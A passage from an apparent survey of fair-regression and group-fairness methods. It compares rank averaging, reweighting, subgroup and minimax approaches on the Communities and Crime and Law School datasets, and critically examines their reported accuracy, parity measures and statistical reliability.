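| Kernel, rank averaging | 0.034 | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.046 | 0.11 |
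| Random forest, Agarwal and colleagues | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.050 | 0.04 |
| Random forest, rank averaging | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.02 |

Before any correction, the KS distance between the two groups' predictions is 0.45 to 0.55 on Communities and Crime but only 0.09 to 0.15 on the Law School data. After rank averaging, very little of the gap remains on either dataset. The crime test sets have about 598 towns, and splitting that many towns in half at random would produce a KS distance of about 0.07 on average. In the Law School test sets, chance alone would produce about 0.03 if 16% of students are non-white. The Law School distances after rank averaging are even lower, at 0.01 and 0.02.

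Rank averaging increases the mean squared error by 24% to 65% on Communities and Crime and by 32% to 40% on the Law School data. These figures do not show that parity always adds much less error for law students. In the crime data, the random forest's typical error (root mean squared error) rises from about 340 to 440 violent crimes per 100,000 residents.

Chzhen and colleagues emphasize that their method improves fairness by a larger percentage than it reduces accuracy. That comparison is not very informative, because a fall in the KS distance counts as a 50% improvement whether it is from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.04 to 0.02. The table also shows only one trade-off between accuracy and fairness for each method. On the crime data, Agarwal and colleagues' method has a lower error than rank averaging but a wider gap, so neither method is better on both measures.

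Rank averaging minimizes squared error, but a planner may care about a different kind of error. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the ranks but replace the weighted average with a single curve that maps ranks to predictions, fitted directly to the outcomes. With squared error, the best curve gives the same weighted average.

Feng and colleagues tested this on Communities and Crime with the *pinball loss*, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates differently. For predictions of the level that crime will stay below in 75% of cases, the loss is 75 for an underestimate of 100 and 25 for an overestimate of 100. They predicted the 25%, 50% and 75% levels for four groups of towns, defined by their predominant race. Over 100 random splits, their method had a lower loss than an earlier one by Liu and colleagues (2022) while keeping the KS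 distance low. The earlier method minimizes the squared distance between the fair and unfair predictions, which need not give the lowest pinball loss.

### Weighting the training data for separation

*FairReweighing* aims for separation, so predictions may differ between groups as far as the actual outcomes do. Before training, it gives each case with group a and outcome y the weight

W(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

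Suppose half of all towns are in group 1 and 20% of towns are high-crime. If 16% of towns are high-crime towns in group 1, each of these gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.16 = 0.625. The high-crime towns in group 2 make up the other 4%, and each gets a weight of 2.5. In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of high-crime towns.

Because hardly any two towns have the same numerical outcome, the method estimates how common each combination is from nearby cases rather than by counting exact matches. One version counts all cases within a fixed distance, while the kernel version gives closer cases more weight.

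*FairReweighing* proves that its method achieves separation on the training data if the inputs are unrelated to group among cases with the same outcome. If that were true, any model that used only those inputs would satisfy separation without weights, so deleting the race column would be enough. The assumption is unlikely to hold for Communities and Crime, where several columns describe residents' race or correlate closely with it, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

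The experiments measure separation with two classifiers that classify rows by group. One uses only the true outcome, and the other also uses the regression model's prediction. If adding the prediction improves the classification, the prediction contains information about race beyond what the outcome provides. The measure I is the average logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two classifiers assign to the correct group. Under separation, I is 0. The table shows averages over 20 runs with linear models, each trained on half of the rows. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model predicts.

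| Method | Law School: error | R² | I | Communities and Crime: error | R² | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.073 | 0.526 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.626 | 0.191 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.518 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.553 | 0.043 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.522 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.548 | 0.046 |
| *FairReweighing*, fixed distance | 0.074 | 0.543 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.562 | 0.022 |
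| *FairReweighing*, kernel | 0.079 | 0.516 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.567 | 0.023 |

On the crime data, an I of 0.191 means that seeing the prediction raises the probability assigned to the correct group by a factor of 1.21 on average. Weighting reduces this factor to 1.02 and lowers R² by about a tenth. On the Law School data, the factor is only 1.06 before weighting, and weighting barely changes accuracy.

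The weighted models violate separation least on both datasets, as expected, since no other method targets it directly. Small differences in the Law School errors mean little. The fixed-distance version has both a higher error and a higher R² than the uncorrected model. This could not happen if both were evaluated on the same test set, so the runs may have used different splits.

### Partial parity

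Researchers can reduce the squared error that parity adds by moving each prediction only part of the way to the rank average. If the original predictions are the best possible, moving them a fraction t of the way adds t² times as much squared error as moving them all the way, so going halfway adds a quarter as much.

On Communities and Crime, moving the random forest's predictions about 86% of the way to parity would give a KS distance near 0.13, if the distance shrinks in proportion. The error would be about 0.030, almost the same as the 0.029 for Agarwal and colleagues' method. Much of the apparent difference between the two methods may therefore come from how strictly they enforce parity.

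Rank averaging requires each case's group at prediction time. If race is not available at that point, a fair method has to find one function of the other columns whose predictions have similar distributions in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues' method can do this because it needs race only during training. The loss from not using race at prediction time depends on how well the other columns predict it. For towns, the loss should be small if the inputs include the share of white residents. LSAT scores and undergraduate grades are much weaker predictors of a student's race.

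Two methods from 2026 require parity only where it matters for a decision. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) requires it only at chosen thresholds. In one version, the share of each group with predictions at or below a threshold must match the share in the whole population. In another, the user also sets that share, such as 50% at the intended median. The method replaces each prediction of a trained model with the value from a grid that minimizes the squared change plus a penalty for falling on the wrong side of a threshold. The penalties are set separately for each group.

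Suppose the penalty for a prediction at or below 0.5 equals a squared change of 0.01. Moving a prediction from 0.42 to just above 0.5 is a squared change of about 0.08² = 0.0064, which is less than the penalty, so the method moves it. Moving one from 0.38 would be a squared change of about 0.0144, so the method leaves it alone. The method moves every prediction between 0.4 and 0.5 in that group to just above 0.5, which leaves a gap below the threshold and a cluster just above it. Charpentier and colleagues warn that such jumps can create unexpected incentives if a decision depends on small differences in the score.

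Le Nhat and colleagues instead require parity everywhere above a threshold. The user sets the threshold α and the share p of each group that must lie at or below it. The method caps predictions with ranks up to p at α and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Above rank p, it averages predictions across groups, as in full rank averaging. If an average falls below α, the method raises it to just above α, which keeps the shares correct but adds some error.

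The six towns from the earlier example show how these options compare. The added error is the average squared change in the predictions, assuming the original predictions were the best possible.

| Requirement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Added error | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 300, 800 | 400, 900, 1,500 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Full parity | 250, 600, 1,150 | 250, 600, 1,150 | 78,300 | 0 |
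| Halfway to parity | 175, 450, 975 | 325, 750, 1,325 | 19,600 | 0.33 |
| Parity at 500 | 100, 501, 800 | 400, 900, 1,500 | 6,700 | 0.67 |
| Parity above 1,000 | 100, 300, 1,150 | 400, 900, 1,150 | 40,800 | 0.67 |

Parity at a single threshold reduces accuracy less than a tenth as much as full parity here, but it leaves the KS distance unchanged. That is acceptable if 500 is the only threshold that affects anyone. If a user later moves the threshold to 850, none of group 1's towns and two of group 2's will be above it. Parity in the upper tail changes only a third of the predictions but reduces accuracy about half as much as full parity, because the groups differ most at the top. Crime rates have a long upper tail, so the same may be true of real towns.

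Charpentier and colleagues applied their method to Communities and Crime with LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees. They report that it narrowed the gaps around the chosen thresholds, typically with a smaller loss of performance than enforcing full parity. Their theory guarantees little for a dataset of this size, because the bound on the violation contains the term K²/N, where K is the number of grid values and N is the number of rows used for the adjustment. With their usual grid of 201 values and about 400 towns, this term is about 100, while the violation cannot exceed 1. They suggest setting K to the cube root of N, which would leave only about seven possible predictions.

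### What parity costs on each dataset

The theorem of Chzhen and colleagues also gives the lowest possible cost of parity. With two groups, the best fair predictor has a higher mean squared error than the best unconstrained predictor by

p₁ × p₂ × (average squared gap between the groups' predictions at equal ranks).

This is at least p₁ × p₂ times the squared gap between the average predictions. Chzhen and colleagues divide the towns by their share of Black residents into groups of 970 and 1,024, with average scaled crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. If the model predicts these averages correctly, parity must cost at least

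0.486 × 0.514 × 0.22² = 0.012.

In those experiments, requiring parity raised the error by 0.008 for the linear model, 0.010 for the kernel model and 0.013 for the random forest. So the gap between the group averages accounts for most of the increase. Judging by the error and R² in *FairReweighing*, a model that predicts the same crime rate everywhere would have an error of about 0.054. The random forest reduces this to 0.020, and requiring parity reverses more than a third of that reduction.

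We can make a similar estimate for law school grades. Non-white students made up about 16.5% of the bar examinees in Wightman's study, and their three-year grades averaged 0.85 standard deviations below those of white students. If the gap in first-year grades is similar, parity should raise the squared error by about 0.165 × 0.835 × 0.85² = 0.10, where the variance of grades is about 1. The full model of Kusner and colleagues explains about 24% of that variance, so parity would remove roughly two-fifths of the model's improvement over a constant prediction. Rosenblatt and Witter's rank correction, which is similar to rank averaging, raised the squared error from 0.776 to 0.848, an increase equal to about a third of their full model's improvement over a constant prediction.

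By this measure, parity adds about the same amount of error on both datasets. The increase looks smaller for law students because most of the variation in their grades is unpredictable, so the error is already high. Parity raises it by only 9%, compared with 65% for the random forest on the crime data.

The accuracy lost by making predictions fair also depends on group sizes. The gap in average outcomes is about 0.95 standard deviations for the towns and 0.85 for the students, but p₁ × p₂, the product of the two groups' shares, is 0.25 for equal groups and only 0.14 when one group makes up 16.5%. Splitting the towns at the median share of Black residents therefore nearly maximizes the loss of accuracy for a given gap.

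The Law School results of Chzhen and colleagues do not fit this account. Their models start with a KS distance of at most 0.15, far below the distance of about 0.35 for LSAT scores alone. If predictions in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, a KS distance of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. With 16% of students non-white, parity should then increase the error by at most 2% of the variance of the predictions. A variable on a scale from 0 to 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the error should rise by less than 0.005, but the linear model's error rose by 0.034.

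Most of that increase must come from something other than parity, perhaps noise in the correction or the choice of model settings. The grades may also not be on the 0 to 1 scale described. The linear model's error of 0.107 implies that they have a standard deviation of at least about 0.33, which is larger than if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Papers that use the same dataset name often test different tasks.

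| Source | Communities and Crime: groups | Law School: target and groups | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and colleagues | 227 communities and the rest | Bar passage, women and men | 10-fold cross-validation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | White majority or not | Grades, white and non-white | 50% training, 50% test |
| Chzhen and colleagues | Share of Black residents, 970 and 1,024 | Grades, white and non-white | 70% training, 30% test |
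| *FairReweighing* | Predominantly white or not | First-year grades, Black and white | 50% training, 50% test |
| Charpentier and colleagues | Share of Black residents, 962 and 1,032 | – | 60%, 20% and 20% |
| Feng and colleagues | Four groups by predominant race | – | 80% training, 20% test |

Even without fairness constraints, a model's results vary between papers. The linear model's error on Communities and Crime is 0.033 in the experiments of Chzhen and colleagues and 0.020 in *FairReweighing*, a gap larger than the change in error that many fairness methods cause. On the Law School data, *FairReweighing* reports an R² of 0.53 for first-year grades, more than twice that of Kusner and colleagues' full model. *FairReweighing*'s extra inputs, such as family income and school cluster, seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

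Even with the same method and data, the way researchers choose model settings can affect the results. Chzhen and colleagues favour accuracy by first keeping the settings with an error within 10% of the best, then choosing the one with the smallest KS distance. In one version of their method, Feng and colleagues favour fairness by first keeping the settings with the smallest KS distances, then choosing the one with the lowest loss.

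"Error" also has more than one meaning. Charpentier and colleagues measure how far fair predictions are from those of the unconstrained model, so that model has an error of 0 by definition. Most other papers measure how far predictions are from actual outcomes. A proper comparison would need one version of each dataset, the same groups and splits, and a full curve of error against group gap for every method.

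## What do the datasets show about small, overlapping or continuous groups?

Methods that protect many overlapping groups at once can remove most of the measured unfairness on the Communities and Crime data, though they reduce accuracy moderately. On the Law School data, protecting each broad group separately works almost as well. Much of this evidence comes from testing models on the same rows they were trained on. All of the methods give very small groups little protection.

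The Law School data have many rows but few of the cases that matter most, which are minority examinees who never passed the bar. Wightman's data include 1,368 Black examinees, of whom about 306 never passed. A test set with a fifth of the rows would contain about 61 of those 306. It would also contain about four of the 19 American Indian examinees who never passed, far too few to compare women with men.

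The Communities and Crime data have fewer rows than the Law School data and many more ways to define a group. Besides the population shares of four racial groups, the columns include each group's income per head and its share of the police force. One set of experiments treats 18 such columns as protected. Splitting each column in two would create 262,144 combinations, or 131 for every town in the table.

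### Fair on each attribute but not on combinations

Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of a class, and a model predicts that all the Black men and white women will pass the bar and everyone else will fail. The model predicts a pass for half of each race and half of each sex, so demographic parity holds for race and for sex, yet it predicts failure for every Black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, name this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

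Requiring fairness for every conceivable subgroup would be hopeless, because the cases that a model gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define from the protected attributes. In their experiments, the rule is a weighted sum with a threshold, such as "the Black share plus half the Hispanic share is above 30%". They measure the unfairness of a model towards subgroup g as

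P(in g and truly negative) × |FP − FP_g|.

FP is the false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases that the model labels positive, and FP_g is the same rate within the subgroup. In the crime data, a false positive is a low-crime town that the model labels high-crime.

Multiplying by the subgroup's size keeps chance differences in tiny subgroups from dominating the measure, but it also protects those subgroups less. A gap of 26 percentage points for a subgroup whose low-crime towns make up 10% of the data counts as 0.026. If those towns make up only 1%, a gap of 50 points counts as 0.005. In a table of 2,000 rows, a limit of 0.005 allows any treatment of a subgroup with ten negative cases.

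The training method is a game between two algorithms, a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Learner trains a linear classifier for accuracy alone.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness, judged by the average of all the classifiers so far.
3. If that unfairness exceeds a chosen limit γ, the method adds a penalty for the subgroup to the Learner's objective.
4. The Learner trains a new classifier that balances error against the penalties so far, and the Auditor searches again.

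After thousands of rounds, the final predictor picks one of the classifiers at random for each case. If both searches were perfect, the game would approach the most accurate predictor within the limit. But Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient solution in the worst case. They use linear regression as a shortcut for both players. The Auditor can therefore miss a subgroup, and the true unfairness may be higher than reported.

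### The trade-off on each dataset

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested the method on four datasets. For Communities and Crime, they predicted whether a town is among the 30% with the most violent crime, so a model that always predicts low crime has an error rate of 30%. The method reduced unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005 but raised the error rate from 12% to 16%, or about 80 more misclassified towns. Removing the remaining unfairness increases error further, to about 21% in the 2017 experiment on the same data.

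They also ran a 2018 method by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues that equalizes false positive rates only across groups defined by a single attribute. On the crime data, it left much more subgroup unfairness at the same error rate. This may be partly because the method can't handle numerical attributes, so the experimenters split each one at its mean, whereas the Auditor used the actual values. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra unfairness came from the split and how much came from ignoring combinations of attributes.

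To check whether the Auditor was missing subgroups, Kearns and colleagues protected only the white and Black population shares and measured unfairness for 400 subgroups on a grid. Unfairness was above 0.02 in 61% of the subgroups before any correction, and no higher than 0.0028 in any of them after 1,301 rounds. This is good evidence that the shortcut works with two attributes, though a search over 18 is much harder. The paper reports that the initial model raised more false alarms in white towns than in Black ones, which is odd. Recorded crime rises steeply with the Black share, so a model trained on it should err the other way, and the published signs may be reversed.

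In the Law School experiment, the protected attributes are race, income, age and sex. Error rises at a nearly constant rate as the limit on unfairness tightens, and the single-attribute method achieves almost the same subgroup fairness as the subgroup method. The small number of protected attributes can't fully explain this, because the single-attribute method does much worse on the Adult data, which have only three.

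The result also comes from a random sample of 2,053 students with about as many failures as passes, which the experimenters drew because so few students fail the bar. The sample's size suggests that the target is whether students ever passed, since about 1,200 of Wightman's examinees never did. If so, the sample contains roughly 300 Black students, of whom about 50 passed. If a pass counts as the positive outcome, a false positive is a student wrongly predicted to pass. The method then places no limit on how often it wrongly predicts failure, the error more likely to deny an applicant a place.

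Both papers measure error and fairness on the rows used for training. That is reasonable for studying whether the game converges, but a model with 122 inputs trained on 1,994 towns would probably be less accurate and less fair on new towns.

### Minimizing the highest group error

Instead of equalizing errors across groups, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

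h* = the model h that minimizes max over k of ε_k(h),

where ε_k(h) is the average error in group k. If some model has the same error e in every group, then its highest error is e, and the minimax model's highest error can't be greater. No group is therefore worse off under the minimax model than under equal errors, and some may be better off.

This method is also a game between a learner, which fits a model to weighted data, and a regulator, which then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error), where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and have errors of 0.01 and 0.05. With η = 10, the second group's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 27%, so the next model fits that group better. The final predictor again picks among the models at random. The groups may overlap, and predictions don't require knowing a case's group.

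Diana and colleagues tested a linear regression on 1,594 communities, grouped by their largest racial group. The ordinary model had its lowest mean squared error, 0.005, on mostly white communities. They report 0.3 for mostly Black communities, but this is probably a misprint for 0.03, because 0.3 would mean a typical error of more than half the scale. The minimax model lowered the highest group error to just under 0.02. Three groups had nearly equal errors, and mostly white communities had a slightly lower one.

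In the original units, and assuming the misprint, the typical error for mostly Black communities fell from about 420 to 340 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, while the error for mostly white communities roughly doubled from 170. The minimax model came close to equalizing the errors, so its theoretical advantage over equal errors was small here. Diana and colleagues could not run the equal-error method on these data because it requires negative weights that can make linear regression unsolvable. They could compare the two methods on COMPAS, where the highest group error was about 0.325 with minimax training, while equalizing raised every group's error to between 0.38 and 0.39.

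If minimizing the highest group error reduces overall accuracy too much, a planner can use bounded group loss, which sets a cap on group error and minimizes overall error under that cap. On the crime data, the first reductions in the highest group error lowered overall accuracy only slightly, and later ones lowered it more. These are training-set results too. According to the theory, the reliability of group errors depends on the size of the smallest group, and the tests on held-out data used much larger datasets. Diana and colleagues report no experiment on the Law School data.

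The conflict between groups may also come partly from using a linear model, which must fit one set of slopes to every kind of town. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, including Communities and Crime with four subgroups defined by income and race. Ensembles of decision trees with no fairness requirement matched methods designed to help the worst group. On the crime data, one fairness method had higher accuracy in its worst subgroup than the tree models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of minimax algorithm may matter less than the choice of model, since *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, describes existing minimax methods as equally accurate and different only in speed.

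### Hard cases without group labels

Organizations often can't collect data on race, or may not use it. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to help the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to it. They train a second model, the adversary, to find the kinds of cases that the main model gets wrong. The adversary receives each case's inputs and true outcome and returns a score f between 0 and 1. The weight of case i among n cases is

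1 + n × fᵢ / (sum of all f).

If four students have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, their weights are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The main model then trains on the weighted data, and it and the adversary keep training in turn. The adversary is a simple linear model, so it can raise the weight of a broad set of examples, such as students with low LSAT scores who passed, but it can't single out individuals.

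The Law School target is presumably bar passage, although Lahoti and colleagues describe it as admission. They measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random student who passed above a random student who failed. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | All students | Worst group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | No | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
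| Robust optimization | No | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Weights by group size | Yes | 0.794 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
| Adversarial weights | No | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| MinDiff | Yes | 0.826 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Adversarial weighting raised the worst group's AUC by 0.008 and the overall AUC by 0.010, so it helped the worst group no more than it helped everyone. The gain may have little to do with race. On Adult, the adversary gave high weights to the rarer outcome even where the model made no mistakes, and it may have done the same for bar failures. MinDiff, which uses group labels to reduce gaps in false positive rates, did slightly better in every column of the results. AUC within a group does not measure whether the model gives that whole group lower predictions.

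The approach assumes that the other columns reveal group membership. As evidence, Lahoti and colleagues report that a linear model can identify race in the Law School data with 94% accuracy. But about 94% of examinees were not Black. If the task was to separate Black examinees from the rest, a model that never predicted "Black" would also be about 94% accurate.

A more basic objection is that wrong labels also look like hard cases. If a clerk records a pass as a failure, the model will probably predict a pass and be marked wrong, and raising the student's weight then trains it toward the false label. Robust optimization is especially vulnerable because it concentrates on the cases with the largest errors, wherever they are. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on Adult by reversing randomly chosen labels. The two methods performed about equally until a fifth of the labels were wrong, after which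 the performance of robust optimization fell much further.

The adversary handles random label errors more easily because they form no pattern it could detect. If police in certain kinds of towns recorded too few assaults, the errors would fall in one region of the data, and the adversary might give those towns more weight. Even correct labels can be unpredictable from the recorded columns, as when a strong student falls ill before the bar exam and fails.

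### What a two-way split hides

All the methods so far need groups or yes-or-no outcomes at some stage, but a town's Black population share is a number. Splitting towns into two groups at a cut-off discards the differences between towns on the same side. The following example uses four towns and a cut-off at 3%.

| Black share | Side of the cut-off | Predicted crimes per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below | 200 |
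| 1% | Below | 600 |
| 10% | Above | 200 |
| 60% | Above | 600 |

Both groups of towns have the same predictions, so the KS distance is 0 and demographic parity holds. Yet the prediction for the town that is 60% Black is three times the prediction for the town that is 10% Black. Rank averaging can't remove this difference unless someone first divides the towns into narrower groups. Grouping them by exact share would leave nearly every town in a group of its own, with no ranks to average.

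Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, measure how the average prediction changes along the whole range of the attribute:

DPVar = Var(E[f(X) | A]).

In the example, the average prediction is 400 for towns at 1%, 200 for towns at 10% and 600 for towns at 60%. Half of the towns are at the overall average of 400 and the other half are 200 away from it, so DPVar is ½ × 200² = 20,000. If the only groups were the two sides of the cut-off, DPVar would be 0.

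DPVar is zero when every value of the attribute has the same average prediction. This is weaker than demographic parity, because the spread of predictions may still differ. Several other measures handle numerical attributes:

- *Explained variance*, the measure that Komiyama and colleagues cap, comes from a linear regression, so it can miss a curved relationship, such as high predictions at both ends of the range and low ones in the middle.
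- *Generalized demographic parity* is the average absolute distance between the average prediction at each attribute value and the overall average. In the example, it is 100.
- *HSIC*, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, compares how similar cases are in their predictions with how similar they are in their attributes. In its simplest form, it adds up the squared covariances between the predictions and each attribute.
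- *Rényi maximal correlation* is the highest correlation between predictions and attributes after any transformation of either, so it is zero only if they are independent.

### Ten demographic columns at once

Estimating the average prediction for each demographic profile is easy with one attribute but difficult with ten, because the usual method for generalized demographic parity evaluates a grid with 18 values per attribute. Ten attributes would mean about 3.6 trillion points. Petrulionyte and colleagues replace the grid with a second neural network. The first network predicts crime from a town's other columns, and the second predicts the first network's output from the town's demographic profile. They train the first network to minimize its squared error plus a multiple of the variance of the second network's predictions, and propose two methods for doing so. FBO uses a formula for how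 the average predictions respond to changes in the first network, while ITD tracks that response through several of the second network's training steps.

Their profile for Communities and Crime consists of four racial population shares, four age shares, the share of foreign-born residents and the share with limited English. They remove these ten columns, incomes by race, other immigration and language columns and the police figures, leaving 72 inputs. Each of five random splits has 600 towns for training the first network to predict crime, 600 for fitting the second, 397 for choosing settings and 397 for testing. The competing methods need no second network, so they learn to predict crime from all 1,200 training towns. Every method fits 32 models per split.

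FBO, ITD and HSIC had the lowest errors over most of the range of DPVar. A penalty on explained variance gave the smallest DPVar but lost much more accuracy. Generalized demographic parity did well only when the fairness requirement was loose. It had to compress the ten attributes into two, which kept only 64% of the variation in the profiles.

HSIC's success is the most useful of these findings for anyone working with a table of this size. The version tested is a linear model that controls only straight-line relationships, and its full search took a median of 0.6 seconds, compared with 9 for FBO and 47 for ITD. The neural networks' ability to find curved relationships brought little visible benefit on these data. But in a simulation built with a curved relationship, HSIC missed it and FBO came close to the best possible trade-off.

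Petrulionyte and colleagues made their detailed comparison with generalized demographic parity rather than with HSIC. They scored each model by its mean squared error plus w times its DPVar, with crime rates standardized to a variance of 1. At w = 2, FBO had the better score in all five splits, with an error lower by 0.020 and a DPVar lower by 0.062. At w = 10, FBO had the better score in four splits, but ITD had the worse score in all five. The splits reuse the same 1,994 towns, and even a better score in all five would give a p-value of 0.0625 in a sign test. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as an indication of consistency, not as confirmation.

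DPVar has to be estimated here because hardly any two towns have the same profile. As a check, it was estimated again with an ensemble of decision trees, and the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.999 across 60 evaluations. The choice of profile is harder to defend, because requiring equal average predictions across age shares as well as racial ones means that a college town and a retirement town should have the same predicted crime rate on average. Some of the accuracy is therefore lost to achieve a kind of equality that few people would demand, and readers can't tell from a single DPVar figure how much of the remaining gap is racial.

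## Do results on these datasets carry over to other settings?

Methods built for demographic parity narrow the gap in predictions between groups on both datasets, and they would probably do the same elsewhere, since rank averaging works on any trained model. Rankings of methods and estimates of lost accuracy are much less likely to carry over, because even within one dataset they change with which groups are compared, which measure is used and which rows are in the test set.

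### The case for using them

Both datasets are public. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) list them under Creative Commons licences, but found no licence for COMPAS. Both datasets also have numerical targets, whereas Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three most popular fairness datasets, have yes-or-no targets. Those three are not obviously better. Fabris and colleagues criticize them for contrived tasks, noisy data and coding mistakes, and point out that many papers compare men and women in German Credit although nobody can reliably recover sex from it.

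The gaps are also large enough to study. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024), a benchmark for estimates of how uncertain a prediction is, reports the KS distance between the groups' actual outcomes for each of its five regression datasets.

| Dataset | Rows | Target | Groups by | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Race | 0.56 |
| Law School | 22,342 | Law school grades | Race | 0.48 |
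| Twins | 68,995 | Prenatal visits | Race | 0.16 |
| IHDP | 747 | Infants' cognitive test scores | Gender | 0.15 |
| Insurance | 1,338 | Medical costs | Gender | 0.10 |

IHDP and Insurance have little unfairness to correct, and a 20% test set would hold only about 150 people from IHDP or 270 from Insurance.

A new method's results on the two datasets can also be compared with earlier ones, at least where the papers used the same columns and groups. And the datasets pose different problems, because the other columns predict race much more accurately in Communities and Crime than in the Law School data.

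### How small a gap can a test set detect?

A test set will show some gap even if the model's predictions have the same distribution in both groups. The usual significance test treats a KS distance as different from zero at the 5% level if it exceeds

1.36 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test cases in the two groups. A 20% test set from Communities and Crime has about 400 towns. With 200 in each group, the threshold is 1.36 × √(2/200) = 0.136, so any distance below about 0.14 is compatible with perfect parity. It is not proof of parity, because a true distance of 0.1 would often go undetected.

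| Test set | Cases in each group | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, 20%, equal groups | 200 and 200 | 0.14 |
| Communities and Crime, 30%, equal groups | 299 and 299 | 0.11 |
| Communities and Crime, 20%, Berk and colleagues' 227 minority communities | 45 and 354 | 0.21 |
| Law School, 20%, 3,307 non-white students of 20,798 | 661 and 3,498 | 0.06 |
| Law School, 20%, 1,701 non-white students of 22,342 | 340 and 4,128 | 0.08 |

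A Law School test set has ten times as many rows, but the threshold falls only by about half, because most of the sampling error comes from the smaller group.

Averaging over many random splits reduces the noise from any single split, but it doesn't remove the upward bias in the KS distance. The distance is never negative, so chance can only raise it when the true distance is zero. A model with perfect parity would average about 0.09 on test sets of 400 towns, however many splits the researcher ran. The splits also reuse the same 1,994 towns, which makes the average look more precise than it is.

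Most before-and-after differences pass this check. For example, chance cannot explain the fall from at least 0.45 to at most 0.16 that Chzhen and colleagues report for crime predictions.

Differences between fairness methods are less certain. With random forests in the same experiments, the method of Agarwal and colleagues left a distance of 0.13 and rank averaging left 0.08. This difference is probably real, since distances produced by chance alone have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. But the difference between rank averaging on a forest (0.08) and on a kernel model (0.09) is too small to distinguish from chance. On the Law School data, the two methods left distances of 0.01 to 0.04, which are too close to the chance level to rank the methods.

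### Instability in the FairlyUncertain results

Rosenblatt and Witter also report how much the KS distance of the predictions varies. The figures after the ± sign are presumably standard deviations over repeated runs, as they are elsewhere in their paper.

| Model | Communities and Crime | Law School |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.644 ± 0.025 | 0.965 ± 0.009 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.638 ± 0.024 | 0.902 ± 0.015 |
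| Grid search | 0.649 ± 0.035 | 0.888 ± 0.019 |
| Normal NLL | 0.370 ± 0.016 | 0.196 ± 0.003 |
| Faithful NLL | 0.299 ± 0.151 | 0.192 ± 0.004 |

Exponentiated gradient and grid search are fairness methods that retrain a model under changing penalties. On Communities and Crime, neither changes the distance by more than 0.006, far less than the variation between runs. Judging by their labels, the versions tested probably limit each group's squared or absolute error instead of requiring parity, which would explain why the distance barely changes.

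The uncorrected Law School model has a KS distance of 0.965 between its predictions for the two groups, so the two sets of predictions hardly overlap. Before correction, the models of Chzhen and colleagues had a distance of at most 0.15 on a dataset with the same name. A distance near 1 is possible if a model uses race and can predict little of the other variation in grades. Suppose the groups' average grades differ by 1.1 standard deviations, but test scores spread the predictions within each group by only 0.3 standard deviations. The gap between the average predictions is then 3.7 times the spread within each group, which gives a KS distance of 0.93, although the actual grades overlap a good deal. Correcting a model that starts near 1 is a very different task from correcting one that starts at 0.15.

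The two NLL models predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each case. Rosenblatt and Witter replace each prediction with a random draw from a normal distribution with that μ and σ, then measure the distance between the groups' draws. They conclude that good uncertainty estimates improve fairness without a fairness intervention.

That conclusion is too strong. Adding noise to predictions generally brings the two distributions closer together, but a school that ranked students by μ would not benefit from it. The noise also seems too large. If μ and σ were right, each group's draws would follow the same distribution as its actual grades, and the KS distance would be 0.48 instead of 0.20.

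Rosenblatt and Witter then varied the maximum depth of the decision trees, choosing depths with similar accuracy, and recorded how much each case's σ changed. For the most affected town, the NLL models' estimates had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12 across depths, or about 280 violent crimes per 100,000 residents on the usual scale of the crime target. An ensemble, which estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several models, was steadier (0.05) but fitted the test outcomes far worse, which can happen when the models agree on a wrong prediction.

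### Measures that depend on a second model

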